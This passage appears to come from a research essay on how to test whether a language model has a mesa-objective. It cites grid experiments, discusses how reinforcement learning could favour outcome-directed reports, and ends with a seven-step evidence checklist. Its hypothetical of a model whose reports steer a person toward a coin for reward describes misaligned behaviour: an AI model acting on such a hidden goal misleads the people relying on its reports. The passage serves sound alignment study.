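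An as-if objective such as "reach the goal" can also predict almost everything a model does and still miss a pattern in its mistakes. In the grid experiments by Arghal and colleagues, the model reliably picked up a key when it needed one to open a door on the way to the goal. When the researchers removed the door, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.

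#### What later training adds

These studies mostly tested models that developers had trained further after teaching them to predict text. For most current systems, this further training includes reinforcement learning, which rewards them for the results of what they write or do. Evidence about these models' goals therefore doesn't show what inference alone implies.

In the coin example, suppose a person uses the trained network's reports to choose a coin, and engineers then reward the network whenever that coin lands heads. The reward favours reports that lead the person to choose the heads-heavy coin. If the network ended up with an outcome-directed objective, the reward would be the obvious explanation.

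Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models develop similar utilities because they learn from overlapping text. That may be right, but a predictor that had only learned to continue text could also make consistent choices by predicting what a consistent writer would choose. Comparing the same model before and after the later stages of training would show which preferences were already there, but not whether they belonged to the model or to the writers it had learned to predict.

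### What to show before claiming a mesa-objective

Before saying that a particular predictor has a mesa-objective, an investigator should be able to do the following.

1. Say what training the predictor has had. If this includes reinforcement learning, test a version from before that stage as well.
2. State the proposed objective precisely enough to calculate the best output for a given input, including any assumptions about the predictor's beliefs and competence.
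3. Find inputs on which rival explanations give different outputs, and show that the proposed objective predicts the results better. The rivals should include other pairs of prior and loss, and a fixed rule with no objective.
4. Find something inside the predictor that scores possible outputs or plans, and show that the predictor uses those scores to choose between them.
5. Change how it scores them, and show that its choices change as the new scoring implies, on inputs not used to find the score.
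6. Establish whether the score concerns accuracy or outcomes, and whether it takes into account the effects of the predictor's own outputs.
7. To claim that the mesa-objective differs from the base objective, find an input on which the two favour different outputs, and show that the predictor follows the mesa-objective.
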